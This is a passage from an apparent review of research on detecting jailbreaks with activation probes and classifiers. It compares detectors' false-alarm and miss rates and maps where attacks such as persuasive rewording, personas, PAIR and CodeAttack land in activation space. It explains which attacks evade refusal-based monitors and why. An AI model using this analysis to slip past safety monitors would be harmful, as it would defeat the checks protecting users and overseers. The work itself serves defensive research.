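Π = AUROC(A's detector, A's refusals) + AUROC(B's detector, B's refusals) − 1

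on the prompts where the two models disagree. It is 0 for any score that the models share, and positive if each detector follows its own model. For comparison, they used the probability that a model's reply will begin with a typical opening of a refusal, which is about as direct a measure of the plan as one can get. Its Π was 0.45 on the set of 1,048 prompts that they used for this test.

Latent Guard's Π on the same prompts was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. This supports Zhao's claim that the first position mainly carries harmfulness and the second mainly refusal. So does a second test, which compared prompts that equally many of the other models refused, to see whether a higher score still predicted refusal by the detector's own model. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by only about 1.15 at the end of the request,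 but by almost 5 just before the reply.

These tests can't rule out that a detector follows a plan all 15 models share. If the models all tend to refuse the same prompts, a detector could follow that tendency and still have a Π near zero. But every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so their plans were far from identical.

### Detection at the refusal's own false-alarm rate

A detector could read a judgement of harm and still detect harmful prompts unreliably, so Mishra and colleagues assembled 2,248 reworded prompts to measure detection. The harmful prompts were 662 requests with surface changes such as slang or misspellings, 750 with a persuasive justification, and 300 in jailbreak-style wrappers. The harmless prompts were 300 requests in the same kind of jailbreak wrapper and 236 ordinary instructions with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal.

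The researchers treated the model's own refusals as one of the detectors. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. The researchers set every other detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. Without this matching, a detector could catch more harmful prompts than the refusals did just by flagging more prompts overall. The figures below are medians over the 15 models.

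| Detector | What it reads | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, as published | End of request | 100 | 62% | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard | End of request | 2,000 | 65% | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | End of request | 2,000 | 81% | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 2,000 | 75% | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 2,000 | 79% | 32.7% |
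| Llama Guard 3 | Text | Its own training data | 81% | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, as published | Just before reply | 100 | 78% | 43.9% |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusal in 13 models and clearly more in none. The word-count classifier, which knows only how often words and two-word phrases occur, had a higher AUROC than the published Latent Guard in every model. It had twenty times as many training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same number raised its AUROC by only about three points. (At the matched false-alarm rate the two caught about the same share, another case where AUROC and recall disagree.)

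Latent Guard's weak performance is partly due to its formula, which averages cosines over all layers. Using the direction between the two class means at a single well-chosen layer instead raised the AUROC from 65% to 74%, and learning the direction from the examples raised it to 81%. But the resulting probe did only about as well as a classifier on sentence embeddings. Its one clear advantage was on persuasive prompts, where its AUROC was 11 points higher, and this required 2,000 examples of each class.

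Latent Guard performed close to chance on jailbreak wrappers, which were put around both harmful and harmless requests. Mishra and colleagues added the share of wrapped harmful prompts that it missed to the share of wrapped harmless prompts that it flagged. Random flagging gives a sum of 1, and Latent Guard's sums ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. On Gemma-3-12B, it flagged 89% of the harmful prompts but also 79% of the harmless ones. On Qwen3-32B, it flagged only 20% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. It seems to have responded mostly to the wrapper, which raised its detection score on Gemma and lowered it on Qwen. Llama Guard 3's sum was 0.50, so the text contained usable information about harm.

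This seems to conflict with Zhao's report that Latent Guard matches or outperforms Llama Guard 3. On Qwen2, for instance, Zhao found that Latent Guard classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks correctly, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Thresholds probably explain much of the difference. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 still ranked persuasive prompts well, but its scores fell below its usual cutoff, so it flagged only 11% of the persuasive prompts whose plain versions it had flagged. When they set thresholds on plain harmless prompts, a linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful prompts that the models had answered, but also 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. Much of the probe's signal therefore came from the rewording.

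### Why a refusal score misses the most effective jailbreaks

Moving Latent Guard's reading position from the end of the request to the last token before the reply raised its detection rate from 23% to 44%, with no other change. At the later position, it outperformed the model's refusal in 12 models and was clearly worse in none. The median improvement within a model was 7.4 percentage points, less than the gap between the two medians in the table.

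Mishra and colleagues give three reasons to think that this gain comes from reading the model's decision better. First, Latent Guard did no better at this position than detectors built as refusal directions. Second, across all 38 readers, those with a Π of 0.25 or more on the reworded prompts beat the refusal by 4 to 10 points, those with 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points, and none fell in between. Third, more harm labels made the probes worse, though they should have helped if the probes had been reading harm. A linear probe just before the reply beat the refusal by 8 points with 100 examples per class but fell 2.5 points below it with 2,000, as its Π dropped from 0.25 to 0.12.

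A detector whose score tracks the model's decision to refuse can still flag jailbreaks that the model answers, because the score is continuous and its threshold can be set low. Suppose the score is the probability of refusal and the detector flags any prompt that scores above 0.2. A plain harmful request might score 0.95. A jailbreak that lowered the probability to 0.3 would usually get an answer, but the detector would still flag it. A better jailbreak that lowered it to 0.01 would get an answer without being flagged, so this kind of detector misses the jailbreaks that work best.

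The results are consistent with this. When applied just before the reply, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the models refused and 18% of those they answered. Many of those answers weren't real compliance, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a set list. Another language model checked the replies to 135 harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answered, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. However, the check covered answered prompts in general, not just those Latent Guard flagged, and the models did fully comply with some of the flagged prompts.

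The models refused 65% of harmful prompts with surface changes but under 5% of the persuasive ones. In one example, Gemma-3-12B explained common techniques for fabricating invoices to a user who claimed to be preventing fraud. Latent Guard missed the prompt at both positions, and a linear probe and Llama Guard 3 missed it too. Depending on the model, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive prompts got an answer and were missed by both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard at both positions.

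Detectors at the end of the request depend less on refusal and, as expected, did relatively better here, catching up to 26% of persuasive prompts. They did worse on the whole set because they caught fewer of the prompts with surface changes, which the models mostly refused anyway. An operator who already has the model's refusals might reasonably care more about the persuasive prompts, but a detector that misses three quarters of them at a 4.5% false-alarm rate adds little protection.

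The same weakness could affect HiddenDetect, because its score is designed to measure refusal. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks lower the refusal signal and delay its peak to later layers, so the detector works to the extent that some signal remains in the layers it reads. JBShield is less exposed, because a push towards compliance can register on its jailbreak direction as evidence of an attack. Its toxic direction is more vulnerable because, much like a refusal direction, it comes from contrasting plain harmful prompts with harmless ones, and a jailbreak that removes the toxic signal will pass undetected.

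The study's main result had one exception. When the threshold was set only on the alarming-sounding harmless prompts, linear and MLP probes trained on 500 or more examples per class did far better than the model's own refusals, even though their outputs barely tracked whether the model refused. The probes' training data had included many harmless prompts of that kind. At the same threshold, however, a linear probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused 4%.

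The comparison also has limits. Each model's threshold was based on about 24 harmless prompts. The phrase list missed some refusals, so the models' true refusal rate is probably higher, which would make the detectors that read the end of the request look even worse. Most importantly, every detector used a single token position, so Mishra and colleagues didn't test probes that combine many tokens, the kind Google and Anthropic use.

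### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic train their probes on much more specialised data than Latent Guard's. The probes cover narrow domains, which are cyberattacks at Google and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic. The main difficulty for Google's team was distribution shift, meaning that prompts in use differ from those in training.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made all their test sets differ from the training data. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table shows how the probes performed on longer inputs.

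| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 9.5% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
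| Probe the team selected | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging over a million-token prompt dilutes a short harmful passage to almost nothing. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a million small weights still add up to more than a few large ones. Using only the highest token scores avoids this problem, but a long harmless prompt has so many tokens that one will probably score high by chance. The selected probe uses ten-token averages as a compromise.

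In multi-turn attacks, a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. Any probe that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at detecting these attacks also flagged most of the harmless conversations built to resemble them. Kramár and colleagues say they haven't fully solved multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks. Their best result came from having a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain 8% to Flash. This gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, although the error bars were wide.

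Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic faced a different problem, because their probe also scores the model's reply as it appears. Their labels say whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe must score each token. If two exchanges began identically and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning, which is harmless in both. They therefore weighted each token's error by e^(s/τ), where s is the probe's score there, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant. This reduces the effect of tokens that score as harmless and heavily penalises confident false alarms, which matter because one flag is enough to block the rest of the reply.

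The probe reads every layer of the model. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, this takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Claude, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It let through only slightly more successful attacks than a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

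Anthropic's final system ran the probe on all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial that didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decided those cases. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage version without a probe. It refused slightly more traffic than that version, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

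Cunningham and colleagues also found that the external classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's caught more attacks than averaging those of two external classifiers. The activations therefore seem to provide information that a classifier reading the text misses, though Mishra and colleagues found little sign of this in their simpler probes.

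This extra information is probably not just Claude's plan to refuse. In the test on jailbreak attempts, an attack succeeded only if Claude gave a harmful answer and the classifier never flagged it. A probe that only tracked whether Claude had decided to refuse would have missed most of those answers. But the probe ran on the answer as well as the prompt, so it may have detected the harm only after Claude began writing it.

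## Where jailbreak prompts land in activation space

Which kind of detector works better depends partly on whether real jailbreaks fall near plain harmful requests, among harmless prompts, or away from both. Several research groups have mapped where jailbreaks fall and got conflicting results.

### A weaker signal of harm

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested whether jailbreaks make a model represent a request as less harmful. They had ChatGPT rewrite 352 harmful questions as harmless ones, keeping most of the words. To get a harmfulness direction, they subtracted the mean activation of the harmless questions from that of the harmful ones. They measured the cosine between this direction and the activations of prompts with and without a jailbreak.

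Jailbreaks that worked lowered the cosine in most of the four models, with the largest drops in Vicuna 13B and much smaller ones in MPT 7B. But the size of the drop didn't predict success. Two jailbreaks that mix the request with unrelated writing tasks tended to cause the largest drops but weren't the most successful. A persona called "evil confidant" caused a smaller drop on Qwen 14B but worked 97% of the time.

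Some of the drop may reflect refusal instead of harm, because Ball and colleagues measured activations at a template tag after the request, where refusal is represented. Most of the drops shrank when they defined the direction using an average over all the prompt's tokens. Zhao later found that some jailbreaks reduce refusal but leave the harmfulness signal mostly intact.

Ball and colleagues also computed a vector for each type of jailbreak by subtracting the plain request's activation from its jailbroken version's and averaging over many requests. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran stopped most jailbreaks of other types. On average, at most 14% of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 57 to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length.

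The 2026 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66 between the vectors of different jailbreaks, which is high for vectors with thousands of coordinates. Except in MPT 7B, the vectors pointed largely against the harmfulness direction. Yet removing that direction from them barely reduced their similarity, so the jailbreaks must share something else, which could be as simple as a long wrapper around the request. The paper's comparison was a failed jailbreak that only translated the request into Italian. Its vector was much less similar to the others, but that could be because a translation adds no wrapper. Failed jailbreaks with wrappers would have made a better comparison.

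*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested the learned-region assumption more directly, on five models and seven attacks. Probes trained on safe and harmful prompts tended to rate jailbreaks as safe, because the jailbreaks had moved towards the safe prompts in activation space. A detector trained only on plain harmful requests would be vulnerable to the same shift.

### Attacks in a region of their own

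Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argued that earlier maps relied on too few prompts. In one map, made with 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. When they redrew it with 5,000 harmful and harmless prompts, the line no longer separated the two, and about half of the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful prompts. In another map, jailbreaks overlapped with harmless prompts when there were 60 prompts of each type, but lay apart from both harmful and harmless prompts when there were 500.

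Their own map of Vicuna-7B's activations used 32,507 prompts. The seven attacks included several kinds of adversarial suffix, rewriting by another language model, and ArtPrompt. In every layer, fewer than 40% of jailbreak activations fell inside the region occupied by plain harmful requests. The jailbreaks formed separate areas, and the shift was largest in the early and middle layers.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the model recognises harm only when a request's activations lie inside a closed region, so an attack can evade recognition by moving them out in any direction. To test this, they shifted the activations of harmful requests by a distance r in a random direction. With no shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the requests. At the lowest layer, resistance fell sharply as r rose from 10 to 20. This fits a closed region, but a random shift changes everything the activations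 represent, so a large one could also stop the model from refusing by disrupting its processing in general.

A one-class detector should do well if jailbreaks leave the harmful region without entering the harmless one. But in the middle layers, where detectors usually work best, the jailbreaks in this study were closer to harmless prompts than they were in other layers.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, found clearer groups in the activations of three models that accept images. They added an image to plainly harmful text requests, which is often enough to make these models comply. Even a blank image raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark by 28%. They sorted the harmful prompts by whether the model refused or answered.

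Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In the activations at layer 19 of LLaVA, the first of these directions separated harmless prompts from all harmful ones, and the second separated refused prompts from answered ones. In the full activation space, the answered harmful prompts clustered tightly around their own centre, and linear probes on the middle and deep layers sorted prompts into the three groups almost perfectly. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality, which suggests that the model had detected the harm.

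To measure how far an image pushes a prompt towards the jailbreak group, Wei and colleagues calculate

s(x) = (h(x) − h(x′)) · d

where h(x) is the activation with the image, h(x′) is the activation for the text alone, and d is a vector of length 1 pointing from the average refused prompt to the average answered one. In the middle and deep layers, answered prompts had larger values of s than refused ones, and harmless prompts stayed near zero. This also held for attacks that moved the harmful content from the text into the image, even though d came from a single dataset.

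A linear probe can still detect jailbreaks that occupy a separate region of activation space if that region lies on the harmful side of the probe's plane. In Wei and colleagues' plot, the refused and answered prompts lay on the same side. But those prompts were openly harmful, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that disguise the request.

### Attacks among harmless prompts

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three-dimensional PCA to plot Llama-3.1-8B's activations for seven families of text jailbreak, four sets of harmless prompts, and XSTest, whose prompts are harmless but sound alarming. The jailbreak families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. The researchers caution that the plots can't show whether all the attacks share a direction in the full activation space.

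*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) found a similar overlap in three small models that accept images. Attacks delivered through images formed fairly compact groups, while text attacks overlapped much more with harmless text. But two thirds of the text attacks in the test set were prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions. These need not ask for anything harmful, so there is less reason to expect them to resemble harmful requests.

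The plots also used layers chosen for detecting attacks in images. For Gemma 3, this was a layer around the 25th, but the detector worked best on text when it used the first 17 layers. Text attacks might therefore be easier to tell apart from harmless text at a layer the plot didn't show.

Azov and colleagues' detector compares a prompt with its nearest labelled neighbours, usually in far more than two dimensions, so its errors are a better test of overlap. On Phi-3.5, it missed 34% of text attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless text, while it missed no image attacks but flagged 11% of harmless images. On Gemma 3, it missed 23% of text attacks and flagged 6% of harmless text, while it missed 29% of image attacks and flagged no harmless images. Some text attacks clearly have mostly harmless neighbours. But because the false positive rates differ so much, these figures don't show that text attacks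 overlap with harmless prompts more than image attacks do.

### Harm signals that survive a successful attack

Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the activation. A signal of harm could therefore weaken in the activation while some heads still produce it. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for such heads in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

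The researchers took the refusal direction from a middle layer and used the model's weights to calculate how much each attention head in the earlier layers contributes to it. They then compared harmless prompts, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks of the same requests. The attacks included adversarial suffixes and PAIR. Because the models are hard to jailbreak, about 10,000 attack prompts produced only 378 usable pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

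In Llama-3, 118 of the 416 attention heads that Yin and colleagues examined clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Under a successful attack, 80 of these behaved much as they did for the plain request, 21 contributed less to the refusal direction, and 17 contributed more. Llama-2 had 82 such heads, of which 43 behaved similarly, 20 contributed less and 19 contributed more. Most of the heads that contributed less were in the first four layers. When the researchers suppressed eight of these heads during plain harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from about zero to 95% in Llama-3 and 82% in Llama-2. Suppressing randomly chosen heads had little effect. An attack can therefore break refusal by changing a few heads, while most of the heads that distinguish harmful requests behave much as before.

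The heads whose output rose are weaker evidence that the model still detects harm. Yin and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to a head's output, in standard deviations of that head's output on harmless prompts. The harmful request had a median effect within ±0.15 on both the rising and the falling heads, while the attack's wrapper had a median effect of about +1.5 on the rising heads and −1.5 on the falling ones. The rising heads seem to respond to the wrapper, and might respond just as strongly if it contained a harmless request.

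The surviving signal is also weaker. Across the middle layers, the heads' average contribution to the refusal direction (ignoring sign) was 44% smaller during successful attacks than during plain harmful requests in Llama-2, and 28% smaller in Llama-3.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) provides similar evidence from features, which are smaller components of the activations. Successful jailbreaks suppressed many of the features that support refusal, but in Gemma-3-4B, one feature that refusal depended on became 16% more active under attack. A detector that combined many components could use the ones that jailbreaks don't suppress.

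### Different features for different attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether successful jailbreaks have a common signature. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts, collected 10,800 attempts, and trained probes on five open models to predict which attempts would succeed. For attack methods included in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and more than 80% on three of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

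The researchers then left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data at a time and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was only 41 to 64% on four of the models, depending on the type of probe. It was 74 to 79% on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

The probes may instead have learned to recognise the jailbreak methods. On Ministral, one method succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with 26% for the median method. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by identifying the method, but this wouldn't help with methods that weren't in its training data. The researchers also note that a universal feature might exist that their probes couldn't detect.

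The more important limit for a jailbreak detector is that every prompt in this dataset was a harmful request. The probes had to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from harmless prompts as a detector must. Prompts from all 35 methods could differ from harmless prompts in the same way, even if the methods succeed for different reasons.

This may also explain the apparent conflict with Ball and colleagues, who found that jailbreak vectors transfer well between attack types. They built their vectors by comparing jailbreaks with plain versions of the same requests, so the vectors include anything jailbreaks have in common, whether or not it explains why some succeed. Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks with each other, which removes much of what the jailbreaks share.

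### Why the maps disagree

Where jailbreak prompts land depends on the attack, even on one model at one layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using Zhao's distinction between a harmfulness signal at the end of the request and a refusal signal in the template tokens after it. The table shows whether each signal was present at layer 27.

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
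|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Yes | Yes |
| DAN, a persona | Yes | No |
| PAIR, rewriting by a language model | No | Yes |
| CodeAttack, a request disguised as code | No | No |
| Harmless prompt | No | No |

A detector that used the harmfulness direction alone would catch only DAN, and one that used the refusal direction alone would catch only PAIR. Both would miss CodeAttack, which landed close to the harmless prompts on both measures. Oddly, PAIR succeeded despite a refusal signal, which suggests that the refusal direction doesn't fully capture the decision to refuse.

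These differences depend on the layer. At layer 12 of the same model, the harmfulness and refusal directions almost coincide, so a detector there couldn't easily tell a loss of one from a loss of the other. In the PCA plots in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), successful jailbreaks resembled harmless prompts at layer 5 and had mostly joined the harmful ones by layer 15. This is the best support for the idea that attacks converge on the harmful region, though some jailbreaks stayed near the harmless prompts even at layer 15. *Revisiting JBShield* describes suffix attacks that were between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful one by layer 32. Some detectors use this movement across layers as a signal.

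The studies also used different models, tokens and measures:

| Study | Models | Layers | Tokens | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Vicuna, Qwen, MPT; Llama added in 2026 | Middle | End of instruction | Cosine with a harmfulness direction |
| Gao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | All | Last of prompt | Two-dimensional map, share inside the harmful region |
| Wei and colleagues | LLaVA, ShareGPT4V, InternVL | All, clearest in middle and deep | Last of prompt | PCA, cosine distance, linear probes |
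| Azov and colleagues | Gemma 3, Phi-3.5, SmolVLM2 | Varies by model | Last of prompt | Two-dimensional PCA, nearest neighbours |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | Heads up to layer 12 or 14 | End of instruction | Contribution to the refusal direction |
| Kirch and colleagues | Gemma, two Llamas, Ministral, Qwen | Each layer, and their average | Last of prompt | Accuracy at predicting success |

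The token at which a detector reads activations matters because an attack can affect some positions more than others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the effect of suffixes to the attention between the suffix and the template tokens after it, which suppresses the representation of the request at those template tokens. A detector that reads only the last template token might find little trace of the request, even though the suffix can't change activations at the request's own tokens, which come before it. The harm signal can also return during the answer. Chua and colleagues found that activations during the answers to DAN and PAIR resembled those during other harmful answers, while the signal returned more weakly for CodeAttack.

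### What a plot can and can't show

Several of these maps show activations with thousands of dimensions in only two or three, so groups that are separate in the full space can overlap in the plot. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts have means 5 units apart in one direction, where each group has a standard deviation of 1, while all the prompts vary with a standard deviation of 10 in two other directions, such as topic and length. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show only topic and length, because they vary most, and the two groups would look mixed. But a plane halfway between the groups would classify 99.4% of prompts correctly. So the overlap in Dang and colleagues' plots doesn't rule out an accurate linear probe, and Gao and colleagues' map doesn't prove that harmful and harmless prompts are linearly inseparable.

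A visible gap in a PCA plot doesn't prove that the separation is useful. PCA is a linear projection, so if a line separates two groups of prompts in the plot, a hyperplane separates the same prompts in the full space. But in 4,096 dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any set of up to 4,097 points, even with random labels, so separating a few hundred prompts is easy. The separation is useful only if the same hyperplane also works on new prompts, particularly those from other sources.

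### Which detector each picture favours

The evidence doesn't support the idea that all jailbreaks land in a single harmful region. Fewer than 40% of Gao and colleagues' jailbreaks fell inside the region for plain harmful requests, and in Chua and colleagues' comparison only the persona jailbreak kept the harmfulness signal. However, a classifier can still detect attacks that land outside the cluster of plain harmful requests if they stay on the same side of its boundary. This seems realistic for role-play and for image attacks that leave the request visible.

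If attacks fall in a region away from both harmful and harmless prompts, the one-class detector has the advantage, as it did with the attack at (1,4) in the earlier two-dimensional example.

Overlap with harmless prompts hurts the one-class detector most. If an attack differs from nearby harmless prompts in only one or two directions, ordinary variation can mask the difference. A classifier can give those directions more weight if it has labelled examples that reveal them.

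For the same reason, classifiers can make better use of the surviving heads. A trained probe can give more weight to the components that keep responding to harm and less to those that attacks suppress. Its training data would need to include harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, or it might learn to detect the wrapper instead of the harm.

One-class detection would look better than a classifier if each family of attack had its own features, because the classifier would need examples of every family. However, the best evidence that families differ in this way is about which attacks succeed, and a one-class detector can catch an unfamiliar attack only if the attack's activations also differ from those of harmless prompts.

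CodeAttack is the hardest case for both methods. Its prompts lay near harmless ones along the two directions that Chua and colleagues measured, so a classifier built on those directions would miss them. A one-class detector might still flag the prompts for their unusual code, but it could also flag programmers who paste in unusual code for harmless reasons.

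## False alarms on unusual and on alarming-sounding harmless prompts

A detector may wrongly flag a harmless prompt that is unusual, such as a piece of strange code, or one that sounds alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A one-class detector is more likely to flag the code, because little in its sample of harmless prompts resembles the code. A detector with a learned harmful region is more likely to flag the question, because the question shares wording with requests for help with violence.

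### Medical images that scored like attacks

Hua and colleagues tested how JailDAM, the one-class detector for models that accept images, handles unfamiliar harmless inputs. They trained its autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet and first ran the usual test, with the rest of MM-Vet as the harmless inputs. Then, without retraining the autoencoder, they added questions about medical images from VQA-RAD and text-only instructions from Alpaca to the harmless inputs.

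| Harmless inputs in the test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| MM-Vet, medical images and Alpaca | 71% | 57% | 95% |

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, falls when a test contains more harmless inputs, even if the detector flags the same fraction of them. Part of the drop from 95% to 57% may therefore come from the number of harmless inputs in the test. AUROC measures how well the detector's scores separate attacks from harmless inputs, regardless of how many there are of each, so its drop is better evidence that the detector separates them less well.

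JailDAM's reconstruction error is meant to be high only for attacks, but it averaged 0.099 on the held-out MM-Vet questions, 0.158 on the attacks and 0.166 on the medical questions. The scores for the attacks and the medical questions overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could have caught most of the attacks and let most of the medical questions through.

Alpaca's instructions were also unfamiliar to the autoencoder, which had trained only on questions about images, but it reconstructed them with little error. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the instructions' simplicity. An autoencoder flags inputs that it reconstructs badly, which may not include every new input, and a developer can't easily predict which new inputs it will flag.

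Nian and colleagues, who developed JailDAM, looked for false alarms using a version that puts a warning before a flagged input, telling the protected model to refuse if the request is harmful. About 98% of the resulting refusals were of real attacks, which they took as a sign that the system was rarely overcautious. But all their harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, the same source as the training data. Hua and colleagues' harder benchmark took its harmless test inputs from datasets that were absent from the training data. On that benchmark, JailDAM flagged 27% of harmless inputs and caught only 71% of attacks.

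### Telling datasets apart

Any test that takes its harmless prompts from one dataset and its attacks from others allows a shortcut like recognising MM-Vet. A detector can tell the datasets apart by length, topic, punctuation or the presence of an image, without responding to harm.

Activations carry a lot of information about a prompt's source. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier using features of Llama-3.1-8B's activations identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 64%, but separated two harmless collections from each other with an AUROC of 87%. Any developer can test a detector on two harmless collections, and an AUROC far from 50% suggests that it responds to something other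 than harm.

Classifiers trained on labelled harm have the same problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%, so these tests required little understanding of harm.

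The probes did much worse on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from a set of forbidden questions. It flagged only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. A plausible reason is that AdvBench consists of instructions, like most of Alpaca, while the probe's harmful examples were questions. Replacing the forbidden questions with BeaverTails helped, but the probe still flagged only 17% of AdvBench.

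One remedy is to build harmless and harmful prompts in pairs. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For its jailbreak data, it puts both requests inside one of 257 public jailbreak prompts or encodes them, for example by reversing the word order. A probe therefore can't infer the label from the wrapper or the general topic. It could still do well by memorising dangerous words unless some of the harmless prompts contain them too.

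### Harmless prompts in alarming words

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions, but at most 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them, so much of what the probes had learned was sentence style. Vocabulary also mattered. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include the question about the Python process.

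Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but that probes don't use this understanding. Their evidence is that the models were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether prompts were safe. But they report this for Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, the kind of data where word counts already separate harmful from harmless prompts well, and not for the reworded prompts or XSTest. The probes' training data also contained few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so training did little to stop the probes from relying on phrasing. The results are stronger evidence against this way of training probes than against probes in general.

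Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of alarming wording. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly, then tested it on 500 alarming-sounding harmless prompts from OR-Bench and 500 attacks with adversarial suffixes. The arrows in the table show how the results changed when they added OR-Bench prompts, labelled harmless, to each detector's training data and repeated the test.

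| Detector | What it uses | Alarming-sounding prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSF | Final-layer activations | 32% → 27% | 38% → 23% |
| HiddenDetect | Closeness to refusal words | 6% → 4% | 83% → 80% |
| SaP | Activations, several planes | 3% → 1% | 73% → 41% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 9% → 8% | 71% → 67% |
| GradCuff | Gradients | 12% → 8% | 90% → 85% |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies of the prompt | 4% → 2% | 95% → 81% |
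| SelfDefend | Another language model's judgement | 55% → 26% | 99% → 99% |

HSF, a small neural network that reads the last few tokens, flagged alarming-sounding harmless prompts almost as often as it caught attacks. HiddenDetect and SaP flagged them about as often as ordinary prompts, for which their rates were 5% and 4%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector that relies on a single layer or a refusal direction places alarming-sounding prompts among harmful ones. This could explain HSF's result, but SaP reads a single layer and HiddenDetect measures closeness to refusal, and neither had the problem.

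The choice of attacks may explain more. Adversarial suffixes often look like gibberish, while OR-Bench prompts are fluent, so a detector that responds to gibberish can catch the attacks without flagging harmless prompts that contain alarming words. SmoothLLM probably benefits from this, because small changes to a prompt tend to break a suffix. The test therefore has its own dataset confound. A detector that does well on it might need a much lower threshold to catch fluent role-play, and could then flag many more alarming-sounding prompts.

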